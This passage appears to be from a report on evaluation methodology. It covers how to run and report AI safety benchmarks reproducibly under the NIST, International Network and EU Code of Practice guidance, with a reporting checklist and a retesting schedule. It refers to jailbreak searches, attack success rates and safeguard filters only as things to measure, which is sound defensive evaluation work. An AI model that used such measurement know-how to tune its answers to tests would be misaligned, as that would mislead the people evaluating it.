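Official guidance supports much of this procedure, but mostly in general terms. NIST, the US standards agency, released its guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. Its practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. The International Network's later guide still links to the draft.

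The NIST AI 800-2 draft encourages testers to consider reporting results for individual items, which other researchers need for paired tests. It also warns that a statistical analysis may leave out variation from prompt formats or the test environment. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by Princeton researchers, objects that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in the final version, and to have reports include worst-case outcomes and the variation between runs on each task.

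The Network's guide is more specific about serving. It recommends that testers document the sampling settings, the company hosting the model, any known serving details and whether safeguards were on, and that they keep full logs from both the model and the grader. It also warns that batching can make outputs vary at temperature zero.

However, the guide excludes tests of safeguards (including automated refusal tests), agents and propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way). It therefore doesn't cover attack success rates or refusal rates, though it does cover many dangerous-capability question sets. The Network notes that many of the guide's practices also apply to agents, and the advice on serving is easy to apply to refusals, but a tester can't cite the guide as a standard for refusal tests. The guide also excludes uplift studies, which NIST covers in a separate draft,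 *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened for comment in November 2026.

To catch a badly configured server, the guide recommends comparing results on the exploratory items with published scores. It suggests two to five such items, and with five, each answer is worth 20 points. The comparison would reveal a broken prompt template that ruins every answer, but not an engine that lowers the model's score by five points.

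The EU code is the only one of the three with a legal role. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent experts wrote the code, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that results are as accurate as possible within the test, and external validity means that they are a fair guide to behaviour outside it. The European Commission's glossary gives examples of ways to demonstrate internal validity, which are not fixed requirements. They include adequate sample sizes, measuring statistical power, disclosing environmental parameters and rerunning tests in different environments.

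Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same inputs, code and conditions. A single deterministic server can achieve that, so a developer also needs to rerun the tests in different environments.

Appendix 3 also requires developers to match the skills of likely attackers and the tools users will have. A capability test with a short reasoning budget or a poor harness would fail that requirement if attackers could do better. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for reruns and enough engineering support to find bugs that lower scores.

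Elsewhere, the code applies something close to a non-inferiority test. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an approved one if, among other conditions, its benchmark scores are no higher "within a negligible margin of error". The new model then doesn't need independent external evaluation. The code doesn't put a number on "negligible", and any model would meet this condition on a benchmark whose scores never change. Developers who rely on this condition should show that the benchmark detects a known increase in capability.

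### What developers disclose

Developers publish system cards, documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. The most relevant comparison is *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It checks what eight developers reported about drawing out their models' capabilities against the EU code's requirements. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

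Some of the sampling details were public. The comparison records that cybersecurity tests had flexible token limits and that tests on weapons of mass destruction reported whether any of five attempts succeeded. Both details help readers interpret a capability score. But the comparison concerns elicitation, so it doesn't show how often developers name the engine, GPU type or numerical precision. Developers have also since replaced the models it covers. Academic papers often leave such details out, as the survey by Pape and colleagues found for inference engines.

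The EU code won't necessarily make these details public. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they elicited the model's capabilities, and how scores compare across settings. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Five samples can reveal a garbled prompt but are far too few to estimate a flip rate.

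### A reporting checklist

The details a tester can report depend on who runs the model. For a hosted model, the tester should write "not disclosed" where the host keeps a detail private, so that readers don't assume the default.

| Item | Model run by the tester | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights file, version and checksum (a code that changes if the file does) | Exact model name and version, with the dates and times of the run |
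| Hardware | GPU type and number | Host and region, and any hardware it discloses |
| Engine | Name, version, kernels and caching | Router settings, and which host answered each request |
| Precision | Format of the weights, arithmetic and stored attention data | The host's stated format, and the result of any test against the published weights |
| Prompt | Exact tokens, template and system prompt | Exact text sent, and any known additions by the host |
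| Sampling | Temperature, rules for discarding unlikely tokens, repetition penalty, seeds, token limit, reasoning budget and attempts | The same, with any setting that the host doesn't support |
| Load | Batch size, or the traffic during the test | Number of simultaneous requests and accounts |
| Safeguards | Each filter, and whether it was on | The same, with blocked requests counted separately |
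| Grader | Model, version, instructions, temperature, server and agreement with human labels | The same |
| Agent set-up | Harness, tools, memory, time limit and treatment of cheating | The same |
| Results | Label for every prompt, missing answers, noise floor, margin, shift under each setting and response to each known change | The same |

A headline score has room for only a few of these details. A useful one could read "4.5% attack success on 1,000 prompts, one attempt each at temperature 0.7; 4.0% to 5.0% across three engines; up 8 points after the reference fine-tuning". Readers can then see how much the settings matter and whether the metric responds to risk. The tester can put everything else in an appendix or data file, leaving out harmful answers that would be unsafe to publish.

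### When to test again

Rerunning everything after each software update would be wasteful, so the size of the retest should match the change.

| What changed | First test | When to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | Compare outputs on about 100 fixed prompts each day | More texts change than in baseline reruns: run the benchmark |
| Grader, its instructions or its server | Regrade the stored answers | Labels flip: have people read those answers |
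| Engine version, kernels, GPU type or batch settings | Compare outputs on fixed prompts | More texts change than in baseline reruns: run a paired test on the full benchmark |
| Precision or quantisation | Paired test on the full benchmark | Always repeat the jailbreak search on the new copy |
| Template, system prompt, filter or default sampling | Paired test on the full benchmark | The difference doesn't fit within the margin: reassess the release |
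| Tools, harness, time limit or reasoning budget | Rerun the capability and agent tests | A score nears a risk threshold: test with the best available set-up |
| Model weights | Full rerun with new attacks | Always repeat the known-effect tests with the new model's answers |
| A new kind of jailbreak or a serious incident | Test the live service on prompts of that kind | The attack works: add the prompts to the benchmark and rerun it |

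The output comparison needs no grader and, as Kadadekar's batching study suggested, is a reasonable screen for safety flips. On an ordinary server, many texts will change between identical runs, so the tester has to compare the count with the noise floor or use deterministic mode. If none of 100 texts change, the true share of similar prompts affected is probably below 3%. That is reassuring about a new kernel, but the comparison would often miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

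The European Commission's code requires developers to update their risk report if they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after further training, new tools, more computation per answer or a serious incident. If a deliberate change triggers an update, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed.

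The code's examples don't include a new inference engine, but one would count if it materially changed how the model behaves. The developer can only find that out by testing. The code allows for this by calling for lighter evaluations at set points, which don't have to meet the full standard of Appendix 3. An output comparison followed by a paired test would be sensible for a change of engine.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company makes six updates in a year, each of which raises the attack success rate by 0.5 points. If the company compares each update only with the previous version and accepts differences of less than one point, all six updates pass, although the rate has risen by 3 points. The company should therefore keep the original model, settings and answers, and compare each update with the first approved version as well as the previous one.
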